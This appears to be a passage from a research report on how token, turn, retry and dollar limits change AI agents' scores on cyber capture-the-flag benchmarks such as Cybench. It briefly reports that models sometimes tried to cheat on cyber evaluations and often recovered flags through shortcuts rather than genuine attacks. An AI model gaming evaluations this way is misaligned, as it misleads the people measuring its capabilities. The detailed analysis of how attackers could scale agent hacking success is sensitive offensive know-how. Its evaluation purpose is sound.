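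The range has no defenders, and agents lose nothing by setting off alarms. The extra token budget could therefore help less on a real network, where defenders are more likely to notice a long attack. The Last Ones may also be becoming less useful as a test, since the technology news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 complete nearly all of it.

### Doubts about the evidence

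Nobody outside AISI and Irregular can inspect their tasks or repeat their tests, though keeping the tasks private makes models less likely to have seen the solutions in training. The evidence is stronger because the two organisations found the same pattern on separate task sets, one with a token limit and the other with a turn limit. The public evidence is less favourable. For example, the model in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* gained almost nothing on Cybench from a doubled token limit. But that is much smaller than the twentyfold increase in AISI's tests, and AISI expects only a modest gain from each doubling.

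A long run also gives a model more time to look for ways to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks. However, AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

Some of the claims are too precise for the small number of runs. In a set of 71 tasks, 8% is about six tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task within 10 million tokens. All five runs would fail within that budget 59% of the time, and if one then succeeded later, the task would wrongly appear to require more than 10 million. Some of the six may be tasks like this. AISI acknowledges that its samples were enough to show that larger budgets help but too small to estimate the true solve rates precisely, and that the plateaus could move with more data. *Optimal stopping* describes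 software AISI has since released that could help, because it keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise.

The agents in the 71-task study also received feedback on whether they had completed the task, which some evaluations don't provide. An agent that learns its flag is wrong can keep working when it might otherwise have stopped. McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without such feedback on five other benchmarks, but not on CTF tasks. The feedback clearly raised success on two of the five, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

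Feedback probably matters less in CTF challenges than in an exam, since an agent can usually recognize the flag by its format. Real attackers usually get similar feedback, so the results are a reasonable guide to what an attacker could do with a larger budget. They are a poorer guide to how much a larger budget would raise scores on a benchmark that ends the run after one submission.

Part of the gain may come from the scaffold. A model can use 50 million tokens only if the scaffold lets it continue past its context window, so the larger budget depends on compaction. AISI and Irregular could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But they gave old and new models similar scaffolds, so the new models' larger gains must depend at least partly on the models themselves. Newer models may write better summaries of their own work and so get more out of the same compaction method.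 A different scaffold might also have helped the older models more.

AISI and Irregular write that many older models levelled off quickly, but all ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' study, including o3, passed the test for continued growth. The test's low threshold explains most of this disagreement, since a model with two late successes in 355 runs could pass and still have a curve that looks flat.

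The claim that newer models get more out of each additional token is also less general than the CTF results suggest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest budget models can use has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In McFadyen and colleagues' results, the trend is weaker outside hacking. The correlation between release date and steepness was 0.94 on CTF tasks and 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

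A larger budget doesn't necessarily change how models compare with one another, either. AISI matched open models with the closed models that performed most like them on 70 tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5. AISI got the same matches when it repeated the test with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

### Fields where extra tokens add little

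Hacking may be unusually well suited to long runs. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks from other fields, comparing the largest token budget that other evaluators typically use with a larger one. The size of the increase varies widely, so the last column gives each average gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Field | Budgets compared | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
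|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, as having little left to gain beyond their usual budgets. SWE-Bench Pro is closer to a plateau, because its usual budget is so large that models have most of their successes well before they reach it. On TerminalBench, all six models were still gaining at 10 million tokens, and the gain beyond the usual budget was small mostly because the budget increase was small. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the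 test had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

HealthBench is the clearest example of a task where extra tokens hardly matter. The model answers a medical question without tools, and a grader compares the answer with a list of criteria written by doctors. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different scaffold or grader might show larger gains.

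AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. A hacking agent can run an exploit, see that it fails and try something else, while a model answering a medical question can't test its advice. Programming should then benefit too, but the evidence is mixed. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI reports that a recent model made new progress with up to a billion tokens. AISI and Irregular also cite METR results suggesting that large budgets don't keep helping on all software tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found strong early gains followed by diminishing returns on open-ended problems, where an agent can always improve its solution and there is no flag to find.

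## Longer attempts compared with repeated attempts

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a challenge can put them all into one run or divide them among ten fresh ones. The better choice depends on how fast the chance of success grows during a run. Let F(t) be the probability that a run has succeeded by the time it has used t tokens. With a total budget B, the chance of solving the challenge is

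F(B) with one run, and 1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k with k runs.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a challenge within 10 million tokens. If its chance within 1 million tokens is 10%, ten independent runs of that length have a 65% chance of at least one success, which beats the single long run. If its chance within 1 million is only 5%, the ten short runs have a 40% chance, and the long run is better.

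In the most detailed CTF experiment, starting fresh runs improved the results of an open model from 2024 more than allowing extra turns did. Tests in other fields suggest that newer models gain less from starting over, but those tests did not include hacking tasks.

### Ten attempts or thirty turns

Wei and colleagues varied the number of attempts and the number of turns for an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba. They used all 40 Cybench challenges, 200 from NYU CTF Bench and 36 from InterCode-CTF. By default, the agent ran 12 times on each task, with 20 turns per run. They used these runs to estimate pass@k for one to ten attempts.

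More attempts and more turns both helped, with diminishing returns. On InterCode-CTF, the baseline was a solve rate of 58% with one attempt of 20 turns. The paper's counts of unsolved tasks give these results for repeated attempts:

| Attempts of 20 turns | Tasks solved out of 36 | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 58% |
| 2 | 24.5 | 68% |
| 3 | 25.9 | 72% |
| 5 | 27.1 | 75% |
| 10 | 29.0 | 81% |

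The second attempt added 3.6 tasks and the tenth added 0.3. Wei and colleagues describe such gains with a curve of the form exp(a × k^−b), where k is the number of attempts. With a = −0.54 and b = 0.40, the curve stays within two percentage points of the results in the table.

Extra turns did less. The next table shows the average number of tasks solved in a single run.

| Benchmark | 10 turns | 20 turns | 30 turns |
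|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (36 tasks) | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| NYU CTF Bench (200 tasks) | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The paper's two averages for 20-turn runs on InterCode-CTF, 20.9 and 19.8, differ by about one task. Since the settings appear to be the same, the difference is probably chance. Going from 20 turns to 30 added no more than that, so that gain could be chance too.

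If the history grows by 1,000 tokens per turn, as in the earlier calculation, one run of 30 turns uses 465,000 input tokens and two runs of 20 turns together use 420,000. The two shorter runs would use slightly fewer tokens, and they solved more tasks on InterCode-CTF, 24.5 compared with 20.9 for the longer run.

In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues tested limits of up to 80 turns and found that single-run scores on InterCode-CTF stopped improving at 40. With eight hours on an H100 processor, which cost less than $36, their hypothetical attacker can make up to 33 attempts of 20 turns at each task, or only 5 attempts of 50 turns. The longer attempts total 250 turns rather than 660, mainly because the later turns of a long run resend so much history. Repeated attempts also cost an attacker less than they would in a test that reran every task, because the attacker can skip tasks already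 solved.

With this budget, the best method raised the InterCode-CTF solve rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to a little over 81%.

### Why the extra turns did so little

Wei and colleagues sorted the failed runs by cause. On Cybench, the average numbers per run were as follows:

| Cause of failure | 10 turns | 20 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of turns | 25.5 | 17.8 | 12.6 |
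| Output in a format the scaffold could not read | 5.8 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Repeated the same response until the limit | 3.6 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Filled the context window | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Wrong flag or other | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| All failures | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

Tripling the number of turns halved the number of runs that failed by running out of turns, but the agent solved only half a challenge more. Most of the runs that no longer hit the turn limit failed later for another reason. Wei and colleagues suggest that long histories overwhelmed the agent and made it forget the required format. The scaffold also didn't compact the history, so some runs filled the 128,000-token context window.

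Other runs stopped making progress long before the limit. In one 60-turn run, the agent began repeating itself on turn 5 and kept doing so until the end. The scaffold only prompted it to proceed with its best judgment. Stopping that run at turn 10 would have left enough turns for five more 10-turn attempts.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* describes a similar problem. Its agent most often failed by using up its allowed interactions. When its first approach was wrong, the agent sometimes identified another weakness to try, but instead of trying it, wrote about subjects such as the significance of CTF competitions.

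Some challenges need long runs. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), most of the successful runs collected as training data took between 5 and 15 turns, but some took as many as 40. The agents solved many of the challenges only once in 12 runs. A test with one attempt per challenge would have missed most of those successes, and a tight turn limit would have ended the longer runs before they succeeded.

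In *CTFExplorer*, a struggling agent tends to start additional agents. Solved cases typically involved only one or two agents, while unsolved cases often involved many, each of which did little before the next took over. The extra agents may not have done harm, but they did not reliably turn a failing search into a successful one.

### Learning from a failed attempt

Wei and colleagues also tested retries that build on the previous failed run. The model reads the record of that run and writes a short note on what to stop doing and what to try, and the scaffold adds the note to the prompt for the next run. This keeps some of what the agent learned without carrying over the whole history.

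| Attempts | Tasks unsolved with notes | Tasks unsolved with blind retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

On the first attempt, before there was any failure to learn from, the agents with notes left 1.1 more tasks unsolved than the agents without them. They had their largest lead, 0.9 tasks, around the fifth attempt, and by the tenth it had shrunk to 0.3. That final lead is weak evidence that the notes helped, because it is smaller than the initial gap between the groups, although the agents with notes did overcome that gap.

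Wei and colleagues attribute the advantage to a more efficient search and point out that format errors fell from 2.9 tasks to 0.2. But blind retries cut them from 2.4 to 0.1, so that drop can't be credited to the notes. The number of tasks on which the agent got stuck repeating itself is better evidence that the notes worked. It fell from 0.9 to 0.6 with notes and only to 0.8 without them, though these numbers are tiny.

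Each attempt with notes also used more compute, so the eight-hour budget allowed at most 15, compared with 33 blind retries. A rough extrapolation of the curve fitted to the blind retries gives about 87% for 33 retries, which leaves open whether 15 attempts with notes would do better. Wei and colleagues nevertheless rank the notes as the most effective method at this budget. They conclude that pass@k understates what an attacker could do, because it assumes the agent learns nothing between attempts.

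### Dividing a fixed token budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared long runs with repeated runs of newer models under the same total budget. They excluded their cyber tasks from this analysis, so it contains no CTF results. For the other five benchmarks, they applied lower caps to runs that had already finished. For example, to simulate ten attempts with a total of 10 million tokens, they counted a task as solved if any of ten runs had succeeded within its first million tokens.

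| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

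Ten runs helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where the model has no tools and each answer takes few tokens. On the three benchmarks where the agent uses tools over many turns, one long run was better until the total budget reached several million tokens.

The large gain on HealthBench may partly come from grading errors. McFadyen and colleagues' automated grader was often too generous or too harsh, and they argue that these errors average out. But keeping the best of ten results favours the generous errors. CTF graders largely avoid this problem because they check for an exact flag.

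TerminalBench is the most similar to a CTF test because its agents work at a command line. If CTF results follow the same pattern, an evaluator with 2 million tokens per challenge should choose one run, while an evaluator with 10 million might do better with several. This is a guess based on a different kind of task, and the best choice also depends on the model.

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. This is probably because newer models recover from mistakes more often, so they need a fresh start less. That would explain why Wei and colleagues' older model did better with retries, though the two studies also differ in their tasks, scaffolds and budgets.

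Some tasks cannot be completed in short runs. AISI's results suggest that The Last Ones needs at least 30 million tokens. If so, dividing 100 million tokens among ten runs would produce no completions, because each run would have only 10 million.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) offers a counterexample from machine-learning research. On one task, doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. A gain of about 3.4 points was needed to justify the doubled time, and taking the best of several 6-hour runs was a better use of the same time. Unlike a CTF challenge, which an agent solves only by finding the flag, that task rewards a higher score, so an agent can get stuck on a mediocre result.

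### How two models can swap places

The number of attempts can also change which model comes first. Suppose a steady model always solves 50 out of 100 challenges and never solves the rest. An erratic model always solves 20, has a 25% chance on each of 60 others and never solves the last 20. Its expected score after k attempts is

20 + 60 × (1 − 0.75^k).

| Attempts | Steady model | Erratic model |
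|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 77% |

The steady model leads by 15 points at pass@1 but trails by 27 at pass@10. Both rankings are valid, and which one to use depends on the situation. A company with the budget for only one run per challenge should choose the steady model. An evaluator concerned about a patient attacker should worry more about the erratic one.

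Training can change how much a model gains from repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen on 33 of its own successful runs. Ten passes over this data raised its single-attempt score on the tasks it had practised on but lowered its score over many attempts, because each new attempt was more likely to repeat the last one. After training, the model got stuck repeating itself on 1.8 of the 36 test tasks, up from 0.9.

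A similar swap in ranking appears outside hacking in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran each model eight times on auditing tasks. Grok 4.6 passed 47% of single attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 44%. The chance of passing twice in a row was 38% for Grok and 29% for Astra. The chance of passing at least one of two attempts is twice the single-attempt rate minus the chance of passing both, which gives 56% for Grok and 59% for Astra. The margins are small, but Astra moves ahead with two attempts because its results on the same task are less consistent.

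### Targets that cannot be reset

All these gains from retries depend on the agent being able to start again from the same position. Wei and colleagues call a target "non-stateful" if it allows this and "stateful" if it doesn't, as with a login page that locks the account.

McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" differently, for any task in which files and other changes persist between turns. A disk-image puzzle is stateful by their definition but not by Wei and colleagues' definition, because the evaluator can restore the original image before each attempt.

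Pass@k overstates the danger to a target that can't be reset. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and each failure has a probability d of locking the attacker out for good. The chance of success within k attempts is then

p × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d).

For p = 20% and ten attempts:

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|
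| 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

The top row is standard pass@10. The bottom row, which equals pass@1, is the right figure if every failure raises an effective alarm. Extra turns are also less useful against a target that can't be reset, because the agent can't undo a bad step. An attacker can still prepare in advance, but this takes a large share of a small budget. Collecting practice runs, training the model on them and testing the result took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours.

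Pass@1 is also limited because it applies to one particular target. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try a hundred companies once each. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, about 20 would succeed.

More attempts also give an agent more chances to find a shortcut that a real target would not have. On Cybench, Milner and colleagues found that only 62% of the flags the median model recovered came from a genuine attack. If an agent finds a challenge's shortcut in 5% of runs, it has a 40% chance of finding it at least once in ten attempts, and pass@10 would count that as a solve.

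### Flag submissions as a separate budget

An agent can also run out of chances to submit the flag. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the agent decrypted a message correctly but submitted the flag with the wrong capitalization. The grader rejected it, and the agent kept working until it submitted the correct version. If the agent had been allowed only one submission, the run would have failed, however many tokens were left.

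How much another submission helps depends on what the agent learns from a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues compared how much the solve rate rose from the first submission to the last under two conditions. In one, the agent learned whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other, it learned only that the scaffold had saved the answer.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
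|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

These results also exclude CTF tasks. Resubmitting helped on every benchmark even without feedback, partly because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct. Most of the gain usually came early. FrontierMath and HealthBench reached 90% of their gain within three submissions, but Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. TerminalBench took 5 with feedback and 14 without.

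The agents often stopped producing new answers before they used up their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a second model judged that at least three consecutive answers were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of the runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where it ended about 66%. A larger token budget or more submissions would have made little difference to most of these runs unless the agent had also changed its approach.

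The number of submissions allowed per run affects how much repeated runs help. Suppose an agent has narrowed the answer to 20 equally likely file names. If it has 20 submissions in one run and is told whether each is correct, it is certain to find the right one. With three submissions, it has a 15% chance. Ten fresh runs with three submissions each allow 30 guesses in total, but the chance of success is only about 80% because later runs can repeat names that earlier runs ruled out.

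The grader's matching rule can also affect how many guesses an agent gets. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues ignored capitalisation and looked for the flag within the submitted text. If their grader accepts any text that contains the flag, an agent could put several candidates into one submission and so make more than three guesses despite the limit of three submissions.

In a live competition, extra submissions also burden other people's systems. *CTFusion* therefore sends only the first correct flag for each challenge to the organisers' server and checks later ones itself. It keeps a separate record for each agent and returns the result only to the agent that submitted the flag, so one agent's success doesn't help another.

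Evaluators often don't report how many attempts they allowed. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 did not state how many submissions each run allowed, and 34 did not state how many runs the model made at each task.

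## What a dollar cap does to Cybench scores and rankings

Kassianik and colleagues limited their Cybench runs by cost in dollars rather than by number of turns, and their best agents scored several times higher than the first agents tested on the benchmark. Larger budgets could account for part of that difference.

### Cybench scores since 2024

Zhang and colleagues announced Cybench in August 2024. They rated each challenge by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. With 15 turns and one attempt per challenge, scores ranged from 5% for Llama 3 70B to 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

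Later that year, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) tested several of the same models with much looser limits. NIST (2024), the US standards agency that housed the institute, published the first results in November. Each agent made ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt and one tool call per message. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published results for OpenAI's o1 and new figures for the older models.

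| Model | 15 turns, one attempt | 100 messages, average of ten attempts | 100 messages, best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 17.5% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | not tested | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1 | not tested | 34.5% | 45.0% |

The first column comes from Zhang and colleagues and the other two from the December report. Some of the gain probably comes from the longer runs, since all four agents in the November test did significantly worse when US AISI counted only successes within 15 messages. But lowering the limit from 100 messages to 50 reduced the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by less than 1%. o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had mostly levelled off.

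Scores rose quickly after that. TakeOverBench, a website that collects benchmark results relevant to AI takeover scenarios, lists Cybench scores of 38% for Claude Opus 4 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 challenges. According to a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of runs on those 35 challenges, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in all of its runs.

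### From $0.80 to $2.10

Kassianik and colleagues ran each model three times on 39 of the challenges, for 117 runs per model. All the models used the same scaffold, and most had a cap of $2.10 per run. The team then replayed the finished runs with a cap of $0.80.

| Model | Solved at $0.80 | Solved at $2.10 | Gain in points | 95% interval for the gain | Additional successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
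| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 | 0.0 to 6.0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 4.3 to 17.1 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 10.3 to 29.1 | 22 |

The intervals come from recalculating the gain on many random selections of the challenges. They show how much the gain depends on which challenges are in the benchmark.

The three models finish in the same order at both caps, but Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.5 by 36 points at $0.80 and by only 20 at $2.10. Opus 4.8 was still gaining as it approached the higher cap, so a budget of $5 might narrow the gap further.

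GPT-5.5 gained little from the higher cap because more money could fix few of its failures. At $0.80 it failed in ten runs, but seven of those were refusals, in which the model or its provider declined the task. The other three runs all succeeded with the higher cap, so the small gain doesn't show that GPT-5.5 makes poor use of extra money.

Opus 4.8's score is surprisingly low, given that the older Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in Anthropic's tests. The challenges that Anthropic leaves out can explain only part of the difference. In a second run in July, Opus 4.8 scored 76.2%, with 28 failures, five of which were refusals. Anthropic's set of 35 challenges leaves out at most five of the 39 that Kassianik and colleagues used, and those could account for at most 15 failures. That leaves at least eight failures that weren't refusals, on challenges that Opus 4.6 had solved every time. The dollar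 cap is an obvious possible cause, although the scaffolds may also have differed.

### How much of the rise came from the budget

The best score in the first Cybench paper was 17.5%, with a single attempt and no hints. Less than two years later, GPT-5.5 reached 94.0%, which is 76.5 points higher. Testing old models with larger budgets gives a rough estimate of how much of that rise the budget could explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 8.7 points when its limit went from 15 turns to 100 messages, about a ninth of the rise. Counting its best result from ten attempts brings the gain to 15 points, or about a fifth.

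The budget could explain more of the improvement over o1-preview, which first scored 10%, 84 points below GPT-5.5. In US AISI's tests, o1-preview gained 15.8 points on its average attempt and 25 points in the best of ten. The average attempt is the fairer comparison in both cases, because Kassianik and colleagues also averaged over runs.

These estimates include some gains that had causes other than the budget. US AISI also changed the scaffold and fixed bugs in some of the challenges. Its agents could see a record of all their earlier steps, whereas the original agents saw only the last three. Even under the same limits, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.5% in the November report and 29.8% in the December one.

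The December results make it very unlikely that an even larger budget could have brought the 2024 models close to 94%. Sixteen of the 40 challenges had first solve times above 75 minutes, and the five models failed all 800 of their combined attempts at them. Permuted, a challenge with a first solve time of 42 minutes, shows what a better model adds. The four older models failed all 40 of their attempts at it, while o1 succeeded in all ten.

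Spending more on older models didn't produce high scores either. A July 2025 copy of Princeton University's Cybench leaderboard lists GPT-4.5 at 17.5% for a total of $265.89, or about $6.65 per challenge. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 solved more than five times as large a share at an average cost of $0.36 per run.

Most of the rise therefore came with newer models, but it may not all reflect better hacking. When Zhang and colleagues chose the challenges, nearly half were too recent to have been in the training data of most models they tested. By 2026, all the challenges had been public for at least two years. Milner and colleagues found that many of the flags recent models recover on Cybench don't come from a genuine attack.

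The effects of model and budget also can't be separated completely, because newer models tend to make better use of long runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per run, so it would probably have succeeded less often under the original 15-turn limit. Measuring the difference would require testing it under that limit.

### Why the unit of the cap changes the ranking

DeepSeek v4 Flash made about seven times as many tool calls per run as GPT-5.5, but each call was cheap. Each model's average price per call is its total cost divided by its number of calls. Opus 4.8's figures are from its July run.

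| Model | Average tool calls per run | Average cost per run | Average cost per call | Calls that $0.80 buys at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | $0.36 | 1.8 cents | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.8 | $0.81 | 3.4 cents | 24 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 144.7 | $0.42 | 0.3 cents | 277 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since later calls usually cost more than early ones, but $0.80 buys DeepSeek more than ten times as many calls as it buys Opus 4.8. Kassianik and colleagues found that most models had nearly all their successes within about 50 calls, while DeepSeek was still solving challenges after more than 800. A limit of 50 calls would hardly affect GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, but it would stop many of DeepSeek's runs at a cost of only about 14 cents each. Opus 4.8 could well overtake DeepSeek under such a limit, although the published figures aren't detailed enough to confirm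 it.

Models with the same score can also differ widely in cost. On the Princeton leaderboard, two older models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both solved 17.5% of Cybench, but GPT-4.5 cost $265.89 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $16.95. A cap of $2.10 per challenge would have stopped many of GPT-4.5's runs and few, if any, of Claude's. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that a sound comparison often has to control for cost, and that the fixed limits on messages and attempts in their own tests mostly did not.

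Token caps and dollar caps can differ just as much in which models they limit. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, lists both costs and tokens for CyberBench, a test of finding and patching software bugs. The model Inkling 2 Small scored 72.7%, used 38 million tokens per test and cost $1.27 per test. Daybreak Blue scored 73.0% with only 3.9 million tokens, but cost $3.97. A cap of 10 million tokens would limit Inkling 2 Small much more, while a $2 cap would limit Daybreak Blue more.

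Score comparisons can also mislead when models have different dollar caps. In Kassianik and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 29.1% on Cybench with a cap of $0.80, and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 35.9% with a cap of $2.10. If the higher cap had added ten points to GPT-5.4 Mini's score, as it did for DeepSeek v4 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini would have come out ahead.

### What a solved challenge costs

Kassianik and colleagues also report a cost per solve, but their figures are about three times too high if read as the cost of one successful attempt. For Opus 4.8's July evaluation, they divide a total of $94.58 by 29.7 solved challenges to get $3.18. The 29.7 is an average over three runs of the benchmark, but the $94.58 must cover all 117 attempts in those runs. If it covered only one run of 39 challenges, the average cost per attempt would be $2.43, which is more than the $2.10 cap allows.

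Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines the expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs, which avoids the mismatch. The last column below uses this definition.

| Model | Cap | Successful runs | Total cost | Cost per solve as published | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, replayed | $0.80 | 89 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
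| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 110 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 93 | $40.66 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 101 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 89 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 50 | $64.58 | $3.78 | $1.29 |

The correction divides every figure by about three, so the order doesn't change. The totals for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro may include spending on runs that the team restarted after errors, which would make these two models look slightly more expensive than they are.

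At the same $2.10 cap, GPT-5.5 costs less per success than DeepSeek v4 Flash and solves more challenges. Kassianik and colleagues describe DeepSeek v4 Flash as the most cost-efficient model, but that is true only of its result at a $0.80 cap. Comparing that result with GPT-5.5's at $2.10 isn't fair, because a lower cap cuts off the most expensive runs of any model. A fair comparison at $0.80 would require GPT-5.5's total cost at that cap.

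An average cost also doesn't show what the next success would cost. Raising DeepSeek's cap from $0.80 to $2.10 added $18.45 to the total and produced 12 more successful runs. The marginal cost was therefore

($48.88 − $30.43) / (101 − 89) = $1.54 per additional success,

about 4.5 times the average of $0.34 up to that point. At the old average, $18.45 would have bought 54 successes.

The additional successes are expensive because raising the cap also increases spending on runs that still fail. At $0.80, 28 of DeepSeek's runs had not succeeded. With the higher cap, 12 of them succeeded and 16 still failed. A buyer can't tell in advance which runs will succeed, so raising the cap makes sense only if another success is worth more than $1.54. The overall average at the higher cap, $0.48, greatly understates the cost of an additional success.

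### Refusals and technical errors

Raising the cap can't help a model that refuses the task. The scaffold stopped a run at the first refusal, which it detected from typical apology phrases or a notice that the provider had filtered the content. The table shows how many failures at the $2.10 cap were refusals.

| Model | Failed runs out of 117 | Refusals among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
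| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 117 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every challenge they didn't refuse, and GPT-5.6 Terra solved all but one, so a larger budget could have added at most one success across the three models. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals were rare after they wrote a prompt telling each agent that it was a cybersecurity expert assessing a system's vulnerabilities.

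Refusals also distort the cost figures. GPT-5.6 Sol solved less than a tenth of the benchmark, but its 11 successes cost 14 cents each, the lowest of any model, because its refused runs cost almost nothing.

The GPT-5.6 scores changed after OpenAI verified the team's account in July. Sol rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra from 65.8% to 85.5%, while Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Sol's gain was about four times the largest gain from a higher cap. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the differences to verification alone, because other things may also have changed between the two sets of runs.

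Leaving refusals out of the calculation doesn't reliably correct for them. Before verification, Terra solved 77 of the 78 challenges it didn't refuse (99%), but after verification it scored only 85.5%. It may have refused a disproportionate share of the hard challenges before verification, and it may have continued to refuse some tasks afterward.

Technical errors have a smaller effect. Six of MiniMax M3's runs ended in provider connection or response errors, and the team counted them as failures. If all six had succeeded, the model's score would have been about five points higher than the reported 76.5%. That difference is twice GPT-5.5's gain from the higher cap. The team restarted GPT-5.5's evaluation, however, when it ran into quota errors. Counting some errors as failures and rerunning others is defensible, but it can change a model's place in a close ranking.

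### Extra spending on defensive investigations

The same study also tested the models on defence. In BOTS v1, a public dataset from the software company Splunk, the agent searches the logs of a fictional company to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack. The 31 questions are worth 10,300 points in total. Each wrong answer reveals a hint, which lowers the points the agent can still earn.

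| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at $2.10 | Gain in points | Gain on Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 81.0% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0.0 | 10.3 |

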